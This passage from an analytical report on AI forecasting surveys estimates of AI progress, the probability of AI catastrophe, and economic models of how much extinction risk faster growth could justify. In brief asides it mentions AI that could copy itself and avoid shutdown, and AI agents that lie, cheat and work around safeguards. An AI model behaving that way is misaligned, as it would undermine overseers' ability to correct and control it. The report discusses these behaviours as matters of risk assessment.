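The four outcomes were closely related, because better language models made all of them more likely, so the results are closer to one big surprise than to four separate ones. If the outcomes had been unrelated, the superforecasters' figures would have implied about a 1 in 32,000 chance of seeing them all, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500.

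The forecasters did overestimate progress on clean hydrogen and on machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. Across all subjects, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate, and neither group did better than simply assuming existing trends would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but no more accurate than that assumption.

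### A Millennium Prize problem 14 years early

LEAP's forecasts were also too low. The Navier–Stokes problem is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Between 18 August and 15 September 2025, LEAP (2025) asked 277 experts how likely AI was to solve one of these problems or substantially help to do so. The median answer was 60% by 2040. The most optimistic quarter gave at least 81%, and the most pessimistic quarter gave 30% or less.

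OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, about a year after the survey closed. A 60% forecast isn't wrong just because the event happened. The problem is how little chance it left for an early solution. If the annual chance had been constant for 15 years, a total of 60% would imply

1 − 0.4^(1/15) ≈ 0.06,

or about 6% in the first year. Most experts presumably expected the chance to rise as AI improved, so they would have given the first year even less.

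By the same calculation, an expert who gave 81% should have expected about a 10% chance in the first year, and one who gave 30% about a 2% chance. The early solution was therefore more than four times as likely on the optimists' view as on the pessimists'. This is a good reason to trust the optimists more about mathematics, but a weaker reason to trust them more about robots or economic growth.

Other groups did worse. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports that the median AI researcher in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey did not expect AI to solve a problem of this kind until about 2054. Todd, who writes about AI and belongs to the LEAP panel, had himself given only a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027.

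### Recent forecasts of AI abilities and revenue

AI beat several other forecasts almost immediately. In late 2025 the median LEAP expert predicted that the best AI would score 33% on a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed. The set contained only 15 problems, so a score of 33% meant solving five.

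In the spring of 2026, experts predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a person. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours. Less than three weeks later, METR measured 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model, which meant that over four-fifths of the increase that experts had expected to take eight months had already happened.

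Todd finds the same pattern in revenue. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to earn a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Even *AI 2027*, which many readers found extreme, predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. But overall, events have moved 70–90% as fast as in that scenario, by its authors' estimate.

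According to Todd, only the heads of AI companies were generally too optimistic, and only slightly. He suggests that what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months. This is generous to some of them, such as Elon Musk, who in December 2024 thought it increasingly likely that AI would surpass any single person's intelligence by the end of 2025.

While some groups expected too little progress, AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that people who took its survey for 2025 were about right on benchmarks but underestimated revenue. These volunteers were unusually bullish, and their median date for AI that is better than people at every cognitive task was 2030.

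There is only weak evidence that their date for human-level AI is also about right. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that volunteers who expected human-level AI by 2030 did no better on the short-term questions than those who expected it later. Two people can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree about whether high scores will let AI replace researchers. Most forecasters also expected little effect on GDP and employment by now, and Todd agrees that they were right.

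AI systems may soon help settle such disagreements. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that they now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. It is less clear how well they handle conditional questions, such as how a new law would affect the date of AGI.

### The chance of a stall

None of these forecasters gave a probability for a stall, so any estimate of one requires some judgement. LEAP's 28% for slow progress is the closest to a direct estimate, but it is a predicted share of votes, and most of the futures it covers would include real progress. The panel's impact scale is more useful for judging AI's effect on the world. In spring 2026, experts gave a 30% chance that AI would matter less than electricity by 2040, and superforecasters gave about 35%.

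Those figures suggest roughly a 20–30% chance that AI's effect on technology at large will stall for many years. Some of the futures in which AI has less impact than electricity did would still bring steady improvement, which is a reason to set the estimate a little lower than the panel's. Forecasters have been fairly accurate about slow economic effects so far, which is a reason not to set it much lower.

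A marked slowdown in AI progress before 2030 seems less likely, perhaps 10–20%. Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would improve, and most of the surveys came before the advances of autumn 2026. But a much lower figure would be hard to defend, because AI companies cannot keep increasing their spending at the present rate until 2030.

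## How likely forecasters think an AI catastrophe is

Forecasts of an AI catastrophe range from well under 1% to 70%, partly because they cover different disasters and different periods. But forecasters who answer the same question also disagree, sometimes by a factor of more than 100, and weeks of discussion have done little to reduce the disagreement.

### The 2022 tournament

The forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, most of whom underestimated AI progress, also estimated the chance of disaster. They considered two outcomes: that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within five years, and that it would cause extinction, which the organisers took to mean fewer than 5,000 people left alive. Hadshar, who reported the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives these median answers:

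| Outcome | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts thought extinction by 2100 was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did, but both groups expected most catastrophes to leave survivors. Dividing each group's median forecast for extinction by its median forecast for catastrophe suggests that if AI killed a tenth of humanity, the superforecasters would put the chance of extinction at roughly 18%, and the experts at 25%.

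Doubts about whether AGI will arrive explain only a little of the gap between superforecasters and experts. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 if AGI existed by 2070. The superforecasters' median was 1%, up from the 0.225% the same people had given for extinction from AI. The experts' median was 6%, up from 2%, and still six times the superforecasters' median.

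The superforecasters, despite their low estimates for AI, and the experts both gave it the largest share when they divided an imaginary $10,000 of extra spending among various extinction risks. The superforecasters did so even though they thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 (4% against 2.13%).

### Why eight weeks of argument changed few minds

Some readers of these results suspected that the superforecasters had not had time to absorb the arguments. The institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how 22 people spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and debating. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists. The 11 "concerned" participants were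 all specialists recommended by Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement.

They estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. They defined this as either human extinction or a collapse that kept the world economy below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for a million years. A permanent dictatorship over a prosperous world would not count.

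The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The median concerned participant's estimate fell from 25% to 20%, though not necessarily because of the sceptics. Three of the six who lowered their estimates cited the growing attention to AI risk among policymakers and the public.

Lack of effort probably doesn't explain why the two sides still disagreed. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well. So the organisers looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change people's estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said that a real demonstration would make them more concerned. The concerned group would worry less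 if years went by without one. Even so, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

Simple arithmetic explains why the sceptics could not expect to move far. A consistent forecaster's estimate today must equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later. Suppose a sceptic at 0.12% gives some warning sign a 10% chance of appearing. Even if a catastrophe were impossible without that sign, the sceptic's estimate after seeing it could be no higher than

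0.12% ÷ 0.10 = 1.2%.

A consistent sceptic would jump to 20% only if they had given the sign at most a 0.6% chance of appearing. Only a very surprising event could therefore move them all the way to the other side's estimate.

The two groups agreed on more than their headline figures suggest. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause human extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very unhappy within the next thousand years. They disagreed mainly about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

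Rosenberg and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to different starting points. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fate of large mammals on most continents after humans, a cleverer species, arrived. The concerned group also put more trust in arguments with many steps.

Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disagreed about how to interpret that last difference. One pointed out that predicting a break with history takes a longer argument than predicting more of the same. Another replied that long arguments about the future are still usually wrong, and that failing to persuade people with good forecasting records is a bad sign. But those records come mostly from short-term political and economic questions. The superforecasters have since predicted AI progress less accurately than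 the AI experts. This only partly supports the concerned group, because both sides already expected very capable AI this century.

The project chose people because they disagreed strongly, so neither 20% nor 0.12% represents any wider group.

### The 2026 panel

The Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP, its expert panel, about AI catastrophe in the panel's ninth survey, between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The median expert put the chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100, according to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The figures for 2050 and 2100 are less than half those given by the tournament's experts four years earlier. The drop may reflect a different mix of experts rather than less concern, because LEAP includes many economists and policy specialists, while the tournament's figures came from about 30 AI experts.

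The panel also gave conditional forecasts for its scenarios of slow progress up to 2030, in which AI remains an assistant, and rapid progress, in which it at least matches the best people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median chances of a catastrophe:

| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
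| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The experts also expected other dangers to rise with the pace of progress. They forecast that Americans would report $70 billion of losses from cybercrime in 2031 if progress was rapid, compared with $46 billion if it was slow. They also saw about a 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democracies would turn authoritarian by 2040. That forecast is relevant to the risk of lock-in, which a count of deaths would not measure.

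They thought smaller disasters were much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public 35%. Comparing the experts' 62% with their 2% for a global catastrophe suggests that AI would cause a global catastrophe by 2050 in about 1 of every 31 futures with such an event.

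Some panellists expected early disasters to prompt protective rules before anything worse happened. The median expert saw a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. This did not count as such a restriction, because Anthropic had already released the models.

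### Does rapid progress cause the extra risk?

These conditional forecasts are the most direct forecasting evidence that acceleration and derailment tend to occur together. The experts thought a catastrophe by 2050 was five times as likely in the scenario where AI advances fastest. But a conditional forecast can link two events without implying that one causes the other.

Suppose, for example, that there is a 50% chance of an AI race between the great powers. A race makes rapid progress 90% likely, and without one it is only 10% likely. The race also leads companies to skip safety tests, which raises the chance of catastrophe from 0.5% to 5.5%. The speed of progress itself has no effect. Then the chance of catastrophe is

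- if progress is rapid: (0.9 × 5.5%) + (0.1 × 0.5%) = 5%
- if progress is slow: (0.1 × 5.5%) + (0.9 × 0.5%) = 1%

These invented numbers reproduce the panel's forecasts for 2050 exactly, yet slowing AI down without ending the race would save nobody.

Timing could also explain part of the gap. If very capable AI arrives by 2030, there are at least 20 years before 2050 in which something could go wrong, compared with only five if it arrives in 2045. But the gap is still fivefold in the forecasts for 2100, so the experts seem to expect slower progress to prevent some catastrophes rather than just postpone them.

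Most panellists probably had a causal effect in mind. In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress would leave governments and society less time to adapt. This mechanism is plausible, but the forecasts are evidence only of what experts believe about it, since nobody has observed an AI catastrophe under either condition.

### Asking AI about the risk

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, which combines the forecasts of four leading language models. The institute says that each week every model searches the web, reads sources and gives its probabilities with a short explanation. On 10 September the median forecast for an AI-caused global catastrophe was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100.

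The four models' median estimate for 2050, 6%, is three times the LEAP experts' 2%. Claude Opus 5 gave 1.5% and GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%. For the median to be 6%, the other two must each have given at least 4.5%, so Opus 5 is the outlier. When each model assumed that AI would score well above the model's own median forecast on the Epoch Capabilities Index by March 2027, the estimated chance of catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42.

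A cumulative forecast is easier to compare with others as a hazard rate. From the date of the forecast to the end of 2050 is 24.3 years, so if the hazard stayed constant, a 6% total would imply

1 − (1 − 0.06)^(1/24.3) ≈ 0.0025,

or about 0.25% a year, roughly 1 in 400. But AIRO's other figures show that the models do not expect a constant hazard:

| Period | Average hazard per year |
|---|---|
| First 12 months | 0.01% |
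| September 2026 to the end of 2030 | 0.11% |
| 2031 to 2050 | 0.29% |
| 2051 to 2100 | 0.14% |

The predicted danger is highest in the 2030s and 2040s and then roughly halves. The constant rate is about 25 times AIRO's forecast for the coming year.

People disagree about how much to trust these forecasts. In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's own test. The best system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction platforms.

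Good Judgment, which provides superforecasters' predictions to clients, rejects the comparison in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the human scores date from 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers. The institute itself lists the age of this data as a caveat. Good Judgment also suspects AI systems of copying the market prices that the test supplied. The forecasts of an older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

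Other evidence is mixed. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, including the superforecasters' median and every AI system, had demonstrably beaten those prices. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters still lead individual bots in Metaculus's comparisons. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* estimates that specialised software narrows the gap to about 31 points against 36.

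AI could match superforecasters on such tests and still be wrong about catastrophe. The tests score predictions within weeks or months, whereas AIRO's forecasts extend as far as 2100. AIRO also chooses its models for general ability, so it does not include Cassi's specialised system.

The models may also be repeating what people have written. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median answer was 10%, and nine-tenths of the models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. Of their explanations, 18% referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments. AIRO's models can also find LEAP's forecasts online, so agreement between the two would be weak evidence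 that either is right.

### Researchers and company insiders

Kauk took the question from AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers, whose answers varied far more than the language models' did. The median of their 1,321 answers was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%. Nine-tenths of the answers were between 0% and 70%. The question had no deadline and covered permanent and severe disempowerment as well as extinction, so it is closer to a question about derailment than one about deaths alone would be.

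Much higher figures reached the public in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Coxon's post drew over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly supported Coxon and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects this and other personal estimates, which the next table lists alongside the surveys.

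| Who | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | AI kills more than 10% of people | By 2050 | 2% |
| AIRO | AI kills at least 10% of people | By 2050 | 6% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No deadline | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Extinction | Within a decade | Over 10% |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Extinction, in the Forecasting Research Institute's paraphrase | Next few decades | 25% |
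| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of the UK AI Security Institute | Superintelligent AI kills everyone | None given | About 50% |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | Extinction, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown | Within three years | 70% |

Paul Christiano, who helped found the field of AI safety, sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). He gave no number that month. People could lose control without dying, so his warning covers outcomes that most of the table leaves out.

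The conditions attached to these estimates matter as much as the numbers. Someone who agreed with Williams's 70% but thought regulation likely could give a much lower overall figure. Irving's estimate could mean a 50% chance that superintelligence arrives and causes extinction, or a 50% chance of extinction if it arrives. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), Irving does not claim precision and mainly wants to stress that basic debates about AI safety remain unresolved.

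Hubinger and the LEAP experts must disagree about the danger itself, because wording does not fully explain the gap between their forecasts. His 10% over a decade implies a risk of about 1% a year, some 13 times the 0.08% implied by the experts' figure for 2050. Yet his figure should be lower than theirs, because he was predicting the death of everyone and they were predicting the death of a tenth of humanity.

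Insiders see new models first, but their published estimates may be unrepresentative. People who already fear AI are more likely to take jobs in AI safety, and those with alarming estimates may be keener to publish them. Selection can have a very large effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event on the subject gave a median estimate of around 50% before the talk began. Researchers gave 5% in the 2023 survey, which used similar wording.

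### Can such numbers guide policy?

In a 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. An insurer can count past house fires, but there are no past AI catastrophes to count and no well-tested theory for calculating the odds. Small changes in wording can also produce very different answers. When members of the public estimated the risk of human extinction, rephrasing the question moved the median from 5% to 1 in 15 million. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reports that even Hinton, who recently called a 10% risk "not unreasonable", added that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate.

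Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about the danger but has some sympathy for their objection. She compares science to a court, which excludes rumours even when they are informative. Such rules slow science down, but Cotra fears governments that dropped them would be more likely to ban vaccines than to regulate AI well.

There may not be enough time to wait for better evidence about AI. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how far carbon dioxide would warm the planet, and the first international assessment report on climate change came 94 years later. Cotra thinks there is a serious chance that applying the usual standards of evidence to AI will get people killed, so she wants to speed up the science. AI agents already lie, cheat and work around safeguards in public view, which gives researchers plenty to study, and she hopes they can agree on enough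 to justify serious technical standards in time. Her argument is a reason to act before the probabilities are reliable, though it doesn't make them more reliable.

Forecasts usually earn trust when people can check them, but a forecast of extinction resists checking. If humanity dies out, nobody will be left to score it. If humanity survives until 2100, the result will reveal surprisingly little. Survival has a probability of 99.88% on the sceptics' view in the adversarial collaboration and 80% on the concerned group's, and

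0.9988 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 1.25.

Surviving the century would therefore favour the sceptics by a factor of only 1.25, far too little to settle the argument. The factor would be 1.03 between the tournament's superforecasters and its experts. This comparison can never favour the pessimists, because only survivors can make it.

The tournament tried to get around the problem by rewarding people for predicting what other forecasters would say. The fifth of the experts who did this best, only five people, put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 0.24%, compared with 3% for all the experts. Hadshar adds that superforecasters scored well mainly by predicting one another, perhaps because they are a small group who often talk. The method also cannot detect a mistake that everyone shares.

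Forecasts of smaller and earlier events are easier to check. AIRO forecasts losses from AI incidents at several scales, and Harford suggests that we might learn something about the larger ones from the smaller. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked 46 biology and biosecurity experts how likely a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people is. Their median estimate was 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI gained certain skills, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Over ten years, those rates would add up to about 3% and 14%. Researchers can test AI for such skills long before they can check the estimates by counting epidemics.

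Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, similarly argues for pricing severe AI risks, since the US government already requires insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks. This could work for a disaster that leaves insurers able to pay, but it is less help with extinction. A long record of small losses could also be a poor guide to a different kind of disaster.

The group medians for the chance of a global catastrophe caused by AI by 2050 range from 0.73% for the tournament's superforecasters to 6% for AIRO. A range of about 1–10% seems reasonable, and there is little basis for a more exact figure. Some decisions do not need one. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey favour slowing or stopping frontier development, though researchers have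 never agreed on the odds. A sceptic in the adversarial collaboration thought the policy response should be the same whether the chance that 60% of humanity would die was 1% or 25%, because both were far too high. This reasoning works well for precautions with few drawbacks, such as testing models before release. It works less well for a measure that would delay cures and growth by decades, because the difference between 1% and 25% could then decide whether the measure was worthwhile.

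## How much extinction risk faster growth could justify

*The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024) weighs the extra wealth AI could bring against the risk that it causes human extinction. In the paper's simplest examples, the acceptable risk of extinction ranges from zero to one in three, depending on how dangerous AI is and how much people value extra wealth.

### When to switch AI off

Suppose society can run advanced AI for T years and then switch it off for good. While AI runs, consumption per person grows at rate g, from c₀ to c = c₀e^(gT). Each year it runs, there is a probability δ that AI kills everyone, so the chance that humanity survives is e^(−δT). For simplicity, Jones makes all the growth and danger happen at once, and the survivors consume c every year from then on.

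Utility, written u(c), measures how good a year of life is at a given level of consumption, with death counting as zero. Society chooses T to maximise

e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT)).

Population size and the weight people give to the future would only multiply this expression, so they do not affect the best T.

Running AI for slightly longer adds a risk δ of losing u(c). It also raises consumption by a fraction g, which is worth g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the utility of one more unit of consumption. Society should stop when the loss equals the gain:

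δ × u(c) = g × c × u′(c)

Rearranging gives the stopping rule:

u(c) ÷ (c × u′(c)) = g ÷ δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million. Spread over the 40 years a typical 40-year-old has left, that is $250,000 a year. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) puts average US consumption at about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption.

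This value rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and less use for another dollar. If AI brings 10% growth and a 1% annual risk, g ÷ δ is 10, and society should run AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. If the annual risk is 2%, the ratio is 5, and society should never start running AI because a year of life is already worth more than five years of consumption.

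How long it takes to get from six to ten depends on risk aversion, γ, which here measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Let c be consumption as a multiple of today's US average. With γ = 1 (logarithmic utility), each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, and a year of life is worth 6 + ln(c). This reaches ten when ln(c) = 4, or when consumption is 55 times today's level, which takes 40 years. With γ = 2, a year of life is worth 7c − 1, which reaches ten when consumption has risen by only 57%.

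| Risk aversion (γ) | Years of AI if δ = 1% | Consumption afterwards | Total extinction risk | If δ = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% | Never start |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% | Never start |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% | Never start |

Jones calls both values of δ "completely made up" and uses them to show how sensitive the answer is. The answer changes from 40 years to never once the annual risk reaches about 1.7% (10% ÷ 6), and no forecast of AI risk is precise enough to distinguish 1% from 2%.

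Logarithmic utility also implies, strangely, that safer AI could make extinction more likely. If the annual risk fell to 0.5%, society would run AI for 140 years and accept a total risk of 50%. Whatever the annual risk and growth rate, the total risk that society accepts never exceeds about 5.4% with γ = 2, or about 2.9% with γ = 3. These limits are more informative than any single row of the table because they don't depend on the invented values of δ.

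### Why infinite wealth is worth so little extra risk

When γ is above 1, utility is bounded, which means that no amount of wealth can raise it past a ceiling. With γ = 2, the formula is

u(c) = 7 − 1 ÷ c.

An average American today has a utility of 6. Doubling their consumption raises it to 6.5, multiplying it by ten raises it to 6.9, and infinite wealth raises it to 7, so they already have six-sevenths of the highest utility that wealth could give them.

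Now suppose AI offers immediate infinite wealth with a probability x of killing everyone, and the alternative is today's standard of living forever. The gamble is worthwhile if

(1 − x) × 7 > 6,

or x < 14.3%. With logarithmic utility there is no ceiling, so any risk short of certain death would be worth taking. Jones finds this unappealing, and economists more often assume that γ is above 1.

Growiec and Prettner prefer a value of 1.5 and note that most estimates from people's behaviour are also above 1. They warn that these estimates reflect how individuals spread their spending over time, and that nobody knows whether they also describe humanity's willingness to risk extinction.

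The ceiling could also rise. The richest person in 1800 could not buy antibiotics, and AI might likewise create goods that no amount of money can buy today. The most important would probably be a longer life.

### Longer lives

The working paper also has a model in which AI can reduce deaths from ordinary causes. Society decides once whether to adopt AI and, if it does, faces the whole extinction risk at once. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, so life expectancy is 100 years. The next table gives the highest extinction risk worth taking.

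| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

With γ = 2, going from 10% growth to infinite wealth raises the acceptable risk by only about two percentage points, while halving the death rate raises it by 24 points. Extra years of life don't lose value as extra consumption does, which is also why Bostrom's life-expectancy model gives such high thresholds.

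Most of the effect comes from simple arithmetic. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year and adds the death rate, so the weight on future years shrinks by 2% a year without AI and by 1.5% with it. The weights add up to 1 ÷ 0.02 = 50 years in the first case and 1 ÷ 0.015 = 66.7 in the second. Longer lives alone would therefore justify a risk of

1 − 50 ÷ 66.7 = 25%.

In slides for a 2025 talk, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones gives similar figures for the acceptable risk: 2% or less when γ is 2 or 3 if AI doesn't lengthen lives, and about 25% if it does. He also raises the possibility of concentrating on narrow AI, such as systems for medical research. If narrow AI could halve the death rate with little danger, the prospect of longer lives would stop being a reason to accept a 25% risk from more powerful AI.

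### Extinction now or later

Jones treats extinction as something that either happens when society adopts AI or doesn't happen at all. Growiec and Prettner also consider disasters that come later. They divide the future by four questions and assign a probability to each:

- p₁: does transformative AI arrive?
- p₂: if so, does it take over the most important decisions?
- p₃: if it takes over, is it misaligned from the start?
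- p₄: if it starts out aligned, is it unable to correct its goals when circumstances change?

They count both extinction and permanent disempowerment as "doom", with a total probability of

(p₁ × p₂ × p₃) + (p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄).

If each probability is 50%, the total is 12.5% + 6.25%, or about 19%. The risk is similar, at 19.5%, if transformative AI is certain to arrive but has only a 30% chance of taking over (p₃ = 30%, p₄ = 50%). But in the first case transformative AI has only a 50% chance of arriving, so similar probabilities of doom can come with very different benefits.

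The second term covers AI that has benevolent goals but makes a mistake it cannot undo. It might maximise a measure of consumption that leaves out something people need, such as fresh water. It might ignore pollution whose dangers became clear only after its goals were fixed. People could also become so dependent on AI that they could not survive if it stopped working.

In their main example, γ is 1.5, the discount rate is 3% a year, and growth is 30% with AI and 1.75% without it. Society should then build transformative AI only in these cases:

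- If extinction would happen immediately or not at all, its probability must be below 0.28%.
- If extinction is certain to happen eventually, it must be at least 196 years away.
- If AI might cause extinction after 50 years because it cannot correct its goals, the probability of that must be below 1.2%, assuming almost no immediate risk.

If the danger keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption, society should never build it.

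The first two limits amount to nearly the same loss. At a 3% discount rate, a year of life 196 years from now counts for 0.28% as much as a year today. Losing everything after that date is therefore about as bad as a 0.28% chance of losing everything now. This makes certain extinction in two centuries look almost harmless, which many people would take as an objection to the discount rate.

### Why one model allows 0.28% and another allows 5%

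Jones's model allows a 4.9% risk with γ = 2, yet Growiec and Prettner's allows only 0.28%, even though they assume less risk aversion and faster growth. The difference comes mainly from the value they implicitly place on life.

They measure consumption in multiples of the minimum needed to survive. Their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that minimum. With γ = 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. At US consumption levels, that is about $17 million, compared with $250,000 in Jones's model.

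If a year of life were worth six years of consumption and the rest of Growiec and Prettner's example stayed the same, the acceptable immediate risk would be about 16%. Their conclusion that society should refuse transformative AI unless it is almost completely safe is therefore much less robust than it appears. The acceptable risk also depends heavily on risk aversion. In their model, it falls from 45% with logarithmic utility to about 1 in 87,000 with higher risk aversion (γ = 2).

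### How much to pay for safety

If AI is coming anyway, society can still pay to make it safer. Growiec and Prettner calculate that, even with logarithmic utility, people should permanently give up 87.5% of their consumption to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. If the immediate risk were 1%, with a further 1% risk of extinction after 50 years, they should still give up 25%.

These shares are less extreme than they sound, because the economy would be growing by 30% a year. Someone who gave up 87.5% of their consumption would be back at today's level in about seven years. But most people could not get through the first years, because they cannot live on an eighth of what they now consume.

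Jones compares AI with the Covid-19 pandemic. The United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of those infected or at risk, depending on how one counts, and many experts think AI is at least as dangerous. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over two decades, that would be about 5% of GDP a year.

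That sum assumes that money can remove the whole risk. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) instead assumes that spending can remove at most half of a 1% risk that arises in ten years. In its model, spending a full year's GDP would lower the risk to 0.75%. Jones gives no weight to future generations and finds that the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years.

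Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best amount to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1% of GDP, and it was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations. In the other third it was usually zero, because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones recommended spending at least 1% of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

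The model's own inputs do not seem to support spending this much. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per American. It would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth only about $33,000 per person if a life is valued at $10 million. The model appears to count only one year's cost for ten years of spending. With all ten years counted, the best amount to spend would be zero for a 1% risk, about 8% of GDP a year for a 5% risk, and about 16% for a 10% risk.

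In the slides, Jones says it is straightforward to justify a smaller budget of a third of 1% of GDP, about $100 billion a year. That is roughly $300 per American, so a year's spending would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by 0.003 percentage points. The first few billion dollars could plausibly achieve more than the model assumes, because the field is still small. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent only about $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020. But nobody has measured how much any such budget would reduce the risk.

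### Who makes the decision

All these models have a single decision-maker who cares about everyone. In practice, several companies and governments make the decision, and each may expect the others to go ahead whatever it does. In Gilson's interview, Jones calls this a prisoner's dilemma. A laboratory cannot stop the race by slowing down, and it may believe it is safer than its rivals, so it keeps going.

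*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares a planner with two competing developers. Suppose AI costs 1 unit to build and has a 90% chance of working, and failure would cost each developer 10 units. A planner who counts both losses should launch only if success is worth at least

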